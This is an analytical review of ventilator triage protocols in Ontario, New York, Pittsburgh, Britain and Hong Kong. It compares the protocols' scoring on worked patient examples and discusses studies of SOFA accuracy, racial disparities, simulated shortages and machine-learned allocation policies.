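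The New York rules apply to people who use a ventilator at home only if they go to an acute care hospital, where staff treat them like any other patient who needs one. The Task Force wanted to avoid taking ventilators from stable long-term users, who would probably die without them. But its solution gives these users a reason to avoid hospital when they are ill.

### Pittsburgh's points

The physician Douglas White wrote the Pittsburgh policy, building on a framework he published with Bernard Lo and others in 2009. It has no exclusions beyond the clinical judgments that doctors make in normal times. According to the policy, excluding whole groups makes people feel that their lives are "not worth saving", and fixed exclusions are too rigid when the number of free ventilators changes from day to day. Everyone gets a score, and hospital leaders decide at least twice a day which scores qualify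 for a bed.

In a severe shortage this can have the same result as an exclusion, since a patient with a poor score will not get a ventilator. That patient remains eligible for one if the shortage eases, but New York's officers also reassess excluded patients when more ventilators become available, so the two systems differ less in practice than they seem to.

The score has two parts. Doctors give 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11 and 4 for 12 or more. They add 2 points if the patient would probably die within five years even after recovering from the present illness, or 4 if death is likely within one year. Totals run from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest totals get priority.

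The policy includes the second part because counting only survivors would be, in its words, a "thin conception" of the greatest good. But the second part counts years crudely. Someone with four years to live gets the same penalty as someone with 18 months, and someone with six years gets none. On the advice of experts in disability rights and rehabilitation, the policy does not list conditions that shorten life, because doctors might apply such a list to everyone with a given diagnosis. Each doctor must instead make an individual estimate, which can account for half of the maximum score.

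Ties go to patients in the younger age band. The bands are 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75 and over 75, with none for children under 12. The policy justifies this preference on the grounds that everyone should have an equal opportunity to pass through the stages of life, which is close to the reasoning behind Persad and colleagues' "youngest first". A hospital should also favour people who are vital to the emergency response, either by subtracting points or by using their role to break ties. A hospital that favours doctors in this way must also favour nurses and the staff who disinfect rooms. A lottery decides any remaining ties.

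The University of Pittsburgh's revised *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) allows a hospital to start ranking patients only after robust efforts to transfer them elsewhere in the region have failed.

### The British draft

The British sheet has no SOFA score. It adds up points for age, frailty and past illness, as follows.

| Part of the score | Points |
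|---|---|
| Age | None below 50 and 1 from 50 to 60, then one more for each further five-year band (so 3 at age 68), up to 6 for anyone over 80 |
| Clinical Frailty Scale | The patient's level, from 1 to 9 |
| Serious events | 2 each for a cardiac arrest in the last three years, and for a chronic condition that caused three or more admissions in the last year or, in current inpatients, a stay of at least four weeks |
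| Long-term illness | 1 each for high blood pressure; diabetes that needs medication; heart failure or lung disease with symptoms at rest or on minimal exertion; severe neurological conditions, including dementia; advanced liver disease; kidney failure that needs dialysis or a transplant; active cancer |

A patient with a total below 8 would go to intensive care. A patient with a total above 8 would stay on a ward, where doctors could try continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), which delivers oxygen under pressure through a mask. If CPAP failed, the patient would get ordinary oxygen and palliative care.

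These points produce some odd results. Heart failure that leaves a person breathless at rest counts the same as high blood pressure. Dementia counts twice, because it earns a point as an illness and doctors following the sheet also match the frailty level to the degree of dementia. An 81-year-old man whose medical problems are well controlled, but who takes no exercise beyond walking, would get 6 points for age and 3 for frailty. His total of 9 would keep him on a ward even if he had none of the listed illnesses.

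A note at the bottom of the sheet lets doctors use clinical discretion instead of following the total blindly. It also calls for special consideration when a stable condition limits someone's activity and so distorts the frailty score. But the sheet does not mention a shortage of beds, and it sets a cut-off, which would not be needed just to rank patients.

### Two patients under the protocols

Suppose Alan and Beryl both need the last ventilator. Alan is 45 and was fit until he fell ill. He is at frailty level 2, has a SOFA score of 10 and has no chronic illness. Beryl is 68, is at frailty level 4 and has a SOFA score of 5. She has high blood pressure and heart failure, with symptoms on minimal exertion. Her doctors expect the heart failure to kill her within five years but not within one.

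| Protocol | Alan | Beryl | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | SOFA 10: yellow | SOFA 5 would be red, but her heart failure excludes her: blue | Alan |
| New York | SOFA 10: yellow, using Ontario's cut-offs | SOFA 5: red, using the same cut-offs | Beryl |
| Pittsburgh | 3 (SOFA 9–11) + 0 = 3 | 1 (SOFA below 6) + 2 (death likely within five years) = 3 | Tie, then Alan by age band |
| British draft | 0 (age) + 2 (frailty) + 0 (illness) = 2 | 3 (age) + 4 (frailty) + 2 (illnesses) = 9 | Alan; Beryl stays on a ward |

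Ontario's exclusion for heart failure covers classes III and IV of a standard scale, which means symptoms on slight effort or at rest. This excludes Beryl, although her organs are in better condition than Alan's. New York's exclusions do not cover her disease, which leaves her years to live. Its officers rank adults largely by SOFA score, so no reasonable cut-offs would put Alan ahead of her. New York's value judgment is that a life saved counts the same however long it lasts. Ontario's drafters thought that a patient with advanced heart disease should not take a bed that could give someone else more years of life.

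The Pittsburgh policy counts both a patient's chance of survival and the years they are expected to live afterward. Beryl's short life expectancy puts her at a 2-point disadvantage, which exactly cancels her advantage in SOFA points. Giving these two things equal weight is a value judgment that cannot be made from prognosis alone. The tie-break adds another value judgment by favouring a person of 45 over one of 68 because the younger person has had less of a life.

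It is harder to say why the British draft differs from New York's. Both are supposed to favour people who are likely to survive, and the British sheet describes frailty as a proxy for a reduced chance of recovery. If age and frailty predicted survival better than organ failure does, Alan might deserve to come first even by New York's standard. Patient records could help to show whether they do. But records could not show that doctors should refuse intensive care to everyone above a certain score, because that depends on how small a chance of survival justifies giving someone a bed, and on who else needs it.

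Small changes can reverse some of these results. If Beryl's doctor expected her to live six years instead of four, her Pittsburgh total would fall to 1 and she would come before Alan. But the policy also lets hospitals sort the totals into three colour groups, with 1 to 3 as the top group. In a hospital that did so, Alan and Beryl would still be tied, and Alan would win because staff would compare age bands before raw scores. Two hospitals that had adopted the same policy could therefore rank the same two patients in opposite orders. The policy calls both methods reasonable, and the argument for groups is that small differences on a largely untested scale should not decide who gets a bed.

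In the British draft, high blood pressure adds one point to Beryl's score, raising it from 8, the cut-off, to 9. A common condition that many people control with a daily tablet would therefore determine whether she went to a ward.

### Who applies the rule

The New York and Pittsburgh protocols both take the allocation decision away from the treating doctor. In New York, that doctor examines the patient and sends the clinical data to a triage officer or committee with no direct contact with the patient. In Pittsburgh, the triage officer is an experienced doctor, usually from intensive care or emergency medicine, helped by a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. The officer should complete the first assessment within 90 minutes, and no shift should last more than 13 hours.

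In the Pittsburgh policy, this separation is meant to promote objectivity, avoid conflicts of commitment and reduce moral distress. Beryl's doctor has a duty to do her best for Beryl, and she cannot fully honour it while also deciding whether Alan needs the ventilator more. If she made the choice, she might favour the patient she knows, and she would have to go on caring for someone she had turned down. An officer who applies one rule to all patients faces this conflict less directly, if at all.

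Distance from the patient also keeps out facts that should not count. An officer who sees only laboratory results cannot respond to a patient's charm or accent, or to a relative pleading in the corridor. A name can still suggest a person's sex or ethnic origin, but a hospital could black it out, as the Seattle dialysis committee did. The Pittsburgh policy does not call for this, and its officers may even meet the family to explain that the treating doctor did not make the decision. Anonymity would not correct a measurement that itself puts some group at a disadvantage, and an officer who cannot see the patient is less likely to notice the problem.

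The separation also has drawbacks. The officer depends on data from a doctor who wants a ventilator for her own patient, and who may overestimate how alert he would be without sedation. Hospitals also have to find the officers. Frolic describes how planners at Hamilton Health Sciences, a hospital group in Ontario, tried to put the provincial protocol into practice. They found that it didn't specify what skills an officer needed, or what would happen if a hospital's only officer had to be in two places at once.

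*Admission triage tool for adult intensive care unit admission in Hong Kong* (Joynt, Leung and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the head of the intensive care unit has the final say. Joynt and colleagues argue that a senior intensive care doctor is likely to be the best person to estimate how much a patient would gain from a bed, and that existing scores cannot do it. Hong Kong has about 7 critical care beds for every 100,000 people, compared with 20 in the United States, so its doctors routinely choose between patients and have more practice at it than most. Within a priority group, they favour whoever would gain the most years of life, and then whoever came first.

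A family that disagrees with a triage officer has limited grounds for appeal. In New York, relatives can object only to procedural or technical faults, such as a failure to consider all the relevant clinical criteria, although the Task Force also wants hospitals to review every case periodically afterwards. In Pittsburgh, an appeal against a first decision must claim an error in the score or the tie-break. Beryl's daughter could argue that her mother will live for six years, but not that life expectancy shouldn't matter, because no appeal may challenge the framework itself. This limit is understandable when a patient needs a ventilator within hours, but it means that any public debate about the framework's values has to happen before the emergency.

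### Taking a ventilator away

Reallocation raises stronger feelings than ranking, but most American drafters accepted it. Piscitello found that 22 of the 26 state guidelines for adults discussed withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The Pittsburgh policy argues that if patients could keep ventilators indefinitely, even when they were unlikely to survive, more people would die overall and access would depend on when a patient happened to fall ill.

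The protocols set different conditions for keeping a patient on a ventilator. Ontario's doctors reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours. They also apply "minimum qualifications for survival", a limit on the resources any one person may use, which the drafters took from practice in war zones and refugee camps. In New York, officers reassess patients at the same times and then every 48 hours, and patients must have improved to keep the ventilator. When a red patient is waiting for one, officers take it from a patient who has not improved, choosing blue patients before yellow ones. They choose at random among patients of the same colour, except that a child may have priority over an adult. They never take a ventilator from a red patient.

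Pittsburgh's officers withdraw treatment from patients who have become substantially worse, if other patients are waiting. A patient who is neither better nor worse after five days could therefore lose the ventilator in New York, but would probably keep it in Pittsburgh.

Suppose Alan gets the ventilator and his SOFA score rises from 10 to 12 in two days. Under Ontario's rules, he is reclassified as blue and leaves intensive care. In New York, he could lose the ventilator to a waiting red patient. In Pittsburgh, his worsening score would count against him if other patients were waiting, but his family could appeal to an independent committee of at least three people, which decides by majority vote. The British working group would have left him on the ventilator, since its brief did not include removal.

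The timing of these reviews also depends on the disease. New York and Ontario planned for influenza. Joynt and colleagues report that Covid-19 patients spent a median of 10 days on a ventilator and stayed in intensive care longer than patients with other viral pneumonias, and they warn doctors to allow enough time for treatment to work. A Covid-19 patient on a normal course might show little improvement at 120 hours. The Task Force expected this kind of problem and asked for data collection during a pandemic so that officials could adjust the rules. The Pittsburgh policy leaves the length of the trial open until doctors know how the new disease behaves.

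### What happened to the British draft

British clinicians had considered ranking patients by SOFA score before. Summers and Suntharalingam recall that somebody proposed a system like Ontario's during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but it "did not gain traction". A group that included Suntharalingam instead developed CRITCON, a scale on which intensive care units report how much strain they are under. It was meant to get hospitals to share patients before any hospital had to choose between patients. In the 2020 version, level 0 is normal and level 4 means that a lack of resources is limiting care.

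The working group, which ran from 21 to 28 March 2020, made CRITCON the first part of its plan. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of healthcare law, chaired it, and the other members were Suntharalingam and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a professor of general practice. The group advised the chief medical officers of the four UK nations and the medical director of the National Health Service in England. It proposed that doctors rank patients only after a central declaration of CRITCON level 4, and only when two patients were competing for the same bed.

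To help with the ranking, the group took up a decision aid by respiratory and intensive care doctors, based on age, frailty and a short list of illnesses. It consulted clinicians, groups representing older and disabled people, and the health department's ethics advisers, who met on 25 March. The group then replaced the numerical scores with written descriptions. It also changed the frailty assessment so that people with stable physical or learning disabilities, autism, sensory loss or mental illness would not be at a disadvantage. The health guidance body NICE had just had to amend one of its own guidelines because of the same problem. Finally, the group removed the pictures that then accompanied the frailty scale, because people might find them demeaning.

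On 28 March the health department and the chief medical officer, who no longer expected a shortage, told Montgomery they would not issue guidance. Someone in one of the professional networks that had received the draft then passed an early version to the press. That version still had the numerical scores and came without the plan that restricted its use to a national emergency. Summers and Suntharalingam say its publication did not influence the department's decision, which was already final. Suntharalingam was a member of the group and so has an interest in how people remember it, but the dates support this account.

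The group meant the leaked sheet to rank patients for the last bed in the country. Taken by itself, the sheet looks like an instruction to keep people over a certain score out of intensive care even if there was a bed for them, so its readers had little chance of understanding what it was for.

The leak gave the group a further reason to publish the final version. The Intensive Care Society's *Assessing whether COVID-19 patients will benefit from critical care* first appeared in April 2020 as professional guidance, without government backing. The Society stresses that doctors should not apply a numerical score or threshold at any stage. Its decision aid still lists age, frailty and serious illness as factors that reduce the likely benefit, but no longer lists high blood pressure or diabetes. The Society notes that the remaining illnesses do not all have equal weight. Doctors place each patient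 in one of five categories, from "expected to survive" to "not expected to survive". At level 4, a team should make the decision where possible, so that no one has to bear it alone.

The Society's version is fairer to someone like a wheelchair user with healthy organs, whom a fixed total could misjudge, but it is harder to check. Anyone could work out from the leaked sheet that being over 80 counted as much as six chronic illnesses, and could object to that. Under the later guidance, a team might give age just as much weight without anyone outside the room knowing. One team could choose Alan and another Beryl, and both would be following the guidance correctly. In this case, removing the numbers left the disputed values in place and made them harder to see.

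The Royal College of Physicians in London and the intensive care societies of Scotland and Wales endorsed the guidance. The Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the Association of Anaesthetists, the British Medical Association and the General Medical Council declined to endorse it formally. Summers and Suntharalingam understand that the British Medical Association nevertheless thought guidance essential and wanted the government to publish a very similar document.

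Six years later the country still had no official framework. On 19 March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations publish ethical and operational principles for allocating adult intensive care if a pandemic saturates it (Recommendation 7). They should consult the public comprehensively and work with the regulators and with professionals in healthcare, law and ethics. The framework must have clear triggers, based at least partly on a UK-wide measure of strain such as CRITCON, and must explain doctors' legal and professional duties. Officials should test it in pandemic exercises, review it against current patient data during a pandemic, and report publicly on any use of it.

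The Inquiry asked for a plan and timeline within six months. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) came out on 14 September, five days before that deadline, and covers all ten of the Inquiry's recommendations.

The Intensive Care Society's *Our response to UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 Report* (2026) focuses on the shortage of beds and staff. The Society calls the lack of capacity a national security vulnerability and wants a live national record of beds, staffing and patient outcomes. More capacity would make it less likely that anyone would have to use a ranking. If beds ran out, doctors would still need to know whether to choose Alan or Beryl, and the Inquiry left that question to the public consultation and the drafters.

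## Studies of patient records: how accurate the scores are and whom they rank last

Many protocols aim to prioritize patients who are likely to survive, and use the SOFA score to identify them. Researchers can test how well this works by calculating scores from the records of patients who received normal care and checking who survived. The main studies come from the United States, where many hospitals had SOFA-based protocols ready and recorded their patients' race.

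### How well SOFA predicts death

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two patients died, with scores of 12 and 6, and three survived, with scores of 4, 6 and 9. Matching each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The 12 is higher than all three survivors' scores, which counts as 3, and the 6 is higher than one and equal to another, which counts as 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

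SOFA does about that well in general intensive care. Ranzani and colleagues, who revised the score in 2025 using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries, put the old version's AUC at 0.77. SOFA did worse in severe Covid-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) cites research on patients with failing lungs, in which SOFA predicted death poorly and less accurately than age did.

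Records from the Bronx show that the score could do little to separate such patients. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, studied 807 people who went on ventilators with Covid-19 in the spring of 2020. At least three-quarters of them had a SOFA score of 6 or less when they went on the ventilator, low enough for New York's top priority group. Yet 543 of them died. More than half of those who scored 6 or less must have died, even if everyone with a higher score did too. In a shortage, New York's rules would have put most of these patients into the same lottery.

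Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 3,707 admissions of ventilated patients in Rochester, New York, about a third of them with Covid-19. They found that 76% of patients in the top band of New York's protocol went home alive, compared with 56% in the middle band and 48% in the lowest, which the protocol would have ranked last. The AUC for the three bands, calculated from these figures, is only about 0.57, partly because 86% of the patients were in the top band.

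The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, is a modest improvement. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, it updates the drugs and devices that count as organ support, aligns the cut-offs with the risk of death, and allows substitute measurements when the usual one is missing. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* adds that every patient on long-term dialysis now gets a set kidney score, whereas scoring used to depend on local practice. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* gives the new score an AUC of 0.79. In 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who lived, SOFA-2 would give the patient who died the higher score in about 79 pairs, and the old score would do so in about 77.

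*Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found that the brain component predicted death best. This complicates triage because doctors have to guess how alert a sedated patient would be. The study does, however, support using the last value from before sedation. It also found that the score performed differently in patients with sepsis than in patients with injuries.

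Ranzani and colleagues conclude that SOFA-2 describes organ dysfunction in a large and varied population of critically ill adults. Their conclusion concerns how ill patients are and doesn't establish who should get a bed. A hospital that wanted to use the new score for triage would need to know how well it distinguishes between patients competing for the last ventilator, who are all very ill.

### Whom the scores rank last

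A score with a good AUC can put patients in roughly the right order and still overstate the risk for a particular group. This is a failure of calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked for it in 95,549 Black and White adults who were in intensive care in 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups, but among patients who scored below 6, the Pittsburgh policy's best band, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients.

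Between 9 and 11 points, however, the death rate was slightly higher for Black patients, though that could be chance. Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average, which would help them survive. When Miller and colleagues accounted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

Tolchin and colleagues studied 2,320 people admitted to Yale's hospitals with Covid-19 between March and August 2020. Software there calculated every patient's SOFA score every four hours. In the first day, 20% of Black patients reached a score of 6 or more, compared with 14% of White and 11% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and other illnesses, Black patients' odds of reaching that score were still 1.49 times those of White patients (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.99).

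Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021), in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, examined an overlapping group of 2,554 patients and found that 11% of Black patients and 15% of White patients died. They concluded that SOFA would have denied care to Black patients whose outcomes were no worse. But the Black patients were younger, with a median age of 62, compared with 75 for White patients. Among patients who scored below 6, Black patients had about half the odds of dying that White patients had, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for age and other factors.

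Whether SOFA overstated Black patients' risk at Yale therefore depends on whether they are compared with all White patients or only with those of the same age. The first comparison may be the relevant one for triage, because New York's triage officers are not allowed to consider an adult's age. They would treat a younger Black patient and an older White patient with the same score as equals, although the younger one would probably have a better chance of surviving. A rule that ignores age to protect old people can thus put a younger group at a disadvantage.

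Boston hospitals scored patients in advance because they expected to run out of beds. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) covers 498 patients in six hospitals in April and May 2020. Nurses collected the measurements for the SOFA score and, at first, also rated each patient's chronic illnesses. The hospitals combined the two into a points total, much as in the Pittsburgh policy. Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) fell in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). The difference would no longer have been statistically significant if one of those 12 had been in a higher priority group, and the comparison with White patients alone was not significant. Hispanic patients and people from poor neighbourhoods did not rank significantly lower overall.

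The Boston score predicted death about equally well in Black and White patients, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.78, and Riviello and colleagues found no significant miscalibration in either group. They think Black patients ranked lower because they were more ill. Among the Black patients, 72% had Covid-19, compared with 32% of the White patients. If this explanation is right, a more accurate score would not have helped the Black patients.

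Massachusetts changed its rules during the study, after critics objected that counting chronic illnesses would harm minorities and disabled people. From 28 April, the hospitals asked doctors to estimate life expectancy instead. Before the change, 19 of 230 patients received the maximum penalty of 4 points, and after it 43 of 268 did. Among Black patients, 3 of 35 received it before the change and 9 of 44 after. There were too few patients to prove that the new rule was worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

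In the Rochester data, by contrast, White patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black or Hispanic patients when they went on a ventilator. Herington and colleagues suspect that the area's two hospital systems serve different populations, and that poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the system they did not study. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a national finding about race applies to its own patients.

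Other scores may have less of this problem. Bradley, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, tested seven pneumonia scores in eight hospitals in Louisville, Kentucky. Six predicted death about equally well in Black and White patients, and the seventh predicted it better in Black patients. But the comparison used AUCs, which do not measure calibration. At the highest levels of two of the scores, White patients died more often than Black patients.

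### How a blood test affects the ranking

None of these scores includes race, but some of the measurements they use differ between racial groups. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level usually means that the kidneys are failing. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher average levels than White patients with equally good kidney function. In Louisville, the median was 1.1 mg/dL for Black patients and 1.0 mg/dL for White patients.

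SOFA gives the first kidney point at a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL. Two patients with equally healthy kidneys could have levels of 1.1 and 1.2. If each has 5 points for other organs, their totals are 5 and 6, which the Pittsburgh policy converts into 1 and 2 priority points. If the patients are otherwise alike, the one with fewer priority points gets the ventilator, even when the triage officer has never seen either of them.

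Miller and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Black patients had lower odds of dying than White patients with the same kidney score, but slightly higher odds than White patients with the same clotting score. Some of the difference in creatinine reflects real illness, however, since 20% of the Black patients and 12% of the White patients had a history of kidney disease. SOFA-2 gives people on long-term dialysis a set score, which makes scoring more consistent across hospitals but will probably still apply to Black patients more often. At Yale, 16% of Black patients had advanced kidney disease, compared with 7.5% of White patients.

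Tolchin and colleagues offer other explanations for the higher scores at Yale. Covid-19 may have affected Black patients more severely, or Black patients may have come to hospital later because discrimination had led them to distrust hospitals. Tolchin and colleagues lean towards late arrival because Hispanic and uninsured patients, who also face barriers to care, did not have higher scores. They call this conclusion tentative, and their records contained no direct information on income. Lowering Black patients' scores would correct a measurement error if creatinine is the cause, but if late arrival is the cause, the scores are accurate and lowering them would compensate for an injustice.

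### Correcting a score by race

Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of patients at each score, and the table shows how many of them die on a ventilator.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| 7 | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| 8 | 36% | 24% | 30% |

A hospital that looked only at the last column could predict a 30% risk for everyone who scores 8. That would be right on average, but too high for group B and too low for group A. The hospital would also rank a group A patient with 7 points above a group B patient with 8, although the group B patient is more likely to survive. Subtracting 2 points from everyone in group B would fix both problems, because patients with equal risks would then have equal scores.

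Miller and colleagues tested such a correction and found that raising the SOFA thresholds by 2 points for Black patients roughly equalised the odds of death among the Black and White patients who would qualify for treatment. In a severe shortage under the Pittsburgh bands, the change would admit another 2,601 Black cases (15.6% of the total), all those with a score of 6 or 7.

At the threshold, this would mean that the hospital accepted Black patients who scored 6 or 7 and refused White patients with the same scores, because of a difference of 1.7 percentage points in their death rates. In the same data, 9.4% of these Black patients and 11.1% of these White patients died. Some White patients with a score of 6 might well have had a better chance of survival than some Black patients with a score of 7. Equalising the average death rate among everyone who qualifies is therefore different from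 treating equal risks equally, and someone has to decide which to aim for.

Correcting a score for accuracy can also lower the priority of a disadvantaged group. In the study by Roy and colleagues, 53 patients were grouped as other races, 48 of them Asian. Their odds of dying were nearly three times those of White patients after adjustment for age, SOFA score and other factors, though the estimate is very uncertain. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* cites research in which women had lower SOFA scores than men but no better short-term outcomes, which suggests that the score understates their risk. If such findings held up, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have to lower the priority of Asian patients and women. People who would correct the score for Black patients but not for these groups have another aim besides accuracy, such as making up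 for discrimination. That may be a good aim, but patient records cannot show whether it is.

A correction also depends on who records a patient's race. In Boston, patients or their relatives reported it, but at Yale clerks generally entered what they observed. With a 2-point correction, a clerk's impression could change a patient's score as much as the difference between healthy and moderately impaired kidneys.

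Other proposals use a patient's address. Tolchin and colleagues suggest giving higher priority to people from deprived areas, and Miller and colleagues discuss setting some beds aside for them. These measures would not make the score more accurate, and they could miss Black patients who live in richer areas. Leaving the score alone is also a value judgment, because it means accepting that some patients will lose a bed to people with a worse chance of survival.

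### Simulated shortages

These hospitals never had to use their protocols to refuse a ventilator. Their records show what happened to patients who received treatment, but not what would have happened without it. Most simulations therefore assume that everyone who goes without a ventilator dies.

This assumption can change who comes first. In the earlier example, a ventilator would raise patient A's chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.9 and patient B's from 0.1 to 0.6, so B would benefit more. In a simulation that assumed both would die without it, the benefit would be 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and A would come first. Riviello and colleagues defend the assumption for Boston, where doctors were putting patients on ventilators only after other treatments had failed. Few patients would resemble A under those conditions, though some might.

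Riviello and colleagues compared their score with a lottery among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. If the hospitals had been 30 ventilators short, the score would have led to 8 additional deaths and a lottery to 23. With a shortage of 140, the numbers would have been 76 and 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The 76 deaths under the score would have included 18 of the 41 Black patients and 58 of the 203 others. But a lottery did not consistently improve the outcome for any racial group.

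Herington and colleagues compared five protocols with a lottery. They repeatedly drew pairs of patients from the Rochester records and, in the main simulation, gave a bed to only one patient in each pair. The table shows the gains over a lottery per 1,000 patients.

| Protocol | Lives saved | Life-years saved | Black patients who got a bed | White patients who got a bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 28.7 | 3,408 | 59.7% | 46.6% |
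| SOFA and severe illness, with ties going to the young | 18.0 | 1,454 | 53.3% | 49.1% |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.7 | 839 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| SOFA and other illnesses (Colorado) | 14.7 | 999 | 52.0% | 49.6% |
| SOFA in three bands (New York) | 13.2 | 416 | 50.5% | 50.0% |

All of these gains are small. A lottery would have left 363 of every 1,000 patients alive. With perfect foresight, the hospital could have chosen a survivor in about 92% of the pairs, which would have saved about 462 of every 1,000. New York's bands achieve roughly an eighth of that possible improvement over a lottery, and ranking by age achieves less than a third.

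Herington and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between saving lives and saving life-years, because ranking by age did best on both. In the table, however, ranking by the exact SOFA score saved two more lives but 160 fewer life-years than Colorado's protocol, so a hospital that could not use age would still have to choose between the two aims.

New York's bands came closest to equal treatment by race but saved the fewest lives. Herington and colleagues call choosing them "levelling down", because Black and Hispanic patients would lose a great deal and White patients would gain little. But their figures imply that, for every 1,000 patients like those in Rochester, replacing the New York bands with an age ranking would save about 13 more Black and 5 more Hispanic patients, while about 7 more White patients would die. White patients would therefore have some reason to prefer the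 New York bands, so the choice is partly a conflict between groups.

### Ventilator policies learned from data

Software can also search for a better protocol. Grand-Clément and colleagues used the Bronx records to produce decision trees, which sort patients through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the SOFA score is above a certain number. Staff can print a tree on a page and discuss it. The software selected one tree for the first decision and others for the reviews after 48 and 120 hours. It worked backwards from the last review, selecting each tree based partly on the later ones.

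The software chose a tree using a penalty for each outcome. Grand-Clément and colleagues set the basic penalty at 100 for a death and 1 for a survival, and raised both by 10% for each further period on the ventilator. They also divided the penalty for a death by 1.5 if the patient had been refused a ventilator or taken off it. So the death of a patient refused at the start counted two-thirds as much as the death of a patient the hospital had accepted. They regard these penalties as a means of finding a policy, and they judged the resulting trees by the number of deaths, counting each patient equally. Changing the penalties within a wide range made little difference.

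In their simulations, the trees reduced the excess deaths from a ventilator shortage by up to 25% compared with New York's guidelines or first come, first served. They also excluded fewer patients than New York's guidelines did. But the trees may not work in other hospitals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested a version that used SOFA, age and body mass index on patients from a different health system, only 12% of whom had Covid-19. It did barely better than a lottery and worse than New York's SOFA bands.

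Li and colleagues trained their own policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out many decisions in a simulation and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. They used 11,773 intensive care admissions from March 2020 to January 2023 and kept the most recent 5,271 for the final test. Each day the policy considers all the patients together and gives the free ventilators to the new patients for whom it estimates the greatest gain in reward. The daily reward is

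reward = survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × *D*

*D* measures how far the racial make-up of the patients who got ventilators differs from that of the patients who needed them. If *p* is a group's share of the patients who needed a ventilator and *q* is its share of those who got one, *D* is the sum over all groups of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*). *D* is zero when *p* equals *q* for every group. The published formula has a plus sign before *D*, but *D* is described in the text as a penalty.

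Suppose two racial groups each make up half of the patients, and one gets 60% of the ventilators. *D* is then about 0.02, and the penalty is about 20 points. Since turning a death into a survival adds 2 points, the policy would allow about ten more deaths that day to avoid this penalty. The penalty rises steeply with the imbalance. If the group gets 51% of the ventilators, the penalty is only about 0.2 points, equivalent to a tenth of a death.

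"Fair" here means that Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients who need a ventilator are equally likely to get one. Chances of survival and other characteristics don't count, so a policy that refused everyone over 80 could be perfectly fair if it met the same share of requests from each racial group. If one group arrives more severely ill, as Black patients may have done in Boston, a well-calibrated survival ranking will give it fewer ventilators, which is unfair by Li and colleagues' measure.

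The next table shows their main results with 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85. Survival is scaled so that 0 is the result with no ventilators and 100 is the result with enough for everyone. The equality ratio is the lowest group's chance of getting a ventilator divided by the highest group's.

| Policy | Survival | Equality ratio | Black patients' requests met | White patients' requests met |
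|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 96.9% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| SOFA bands | 80.9 | 92.4% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| SOFA, illness and age | 82.0 | 90.7% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Learned, without the fairness term | 84.8 | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Learned, with the fairness term | 85.4 | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

Without the fairness term, the learned policy saved more lives than the existing protocols but treated the groups less equally than any other policy in the table. One reason may be that Black patients needed a ventilator for 5.9 days on average and White patients for 4.3. A policy that tries to save as many people as possible with few machines will tend to favour patients who need them for less time.

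The fairness term removed most of this inequality without reducing survival. But Li and colleagues had tried several weights for the term and reported the one just before survival began to fall, so a hospital that wanted more equality would have had to decide how many additional deaths to accept.

These results come from simulations in which patients kept their ventilators until they recovered or died. When Li and colleagues allowed daily reallocation, survival under the learned policy with the fairness term rose from 85.4 to 90.5 percent, and even a lottery reached 83.1 percent. The choice to allow reallocation, which people make on ethical grounds, therefore affected survival at least as much as replacing the SOFA bands with the learned policy.

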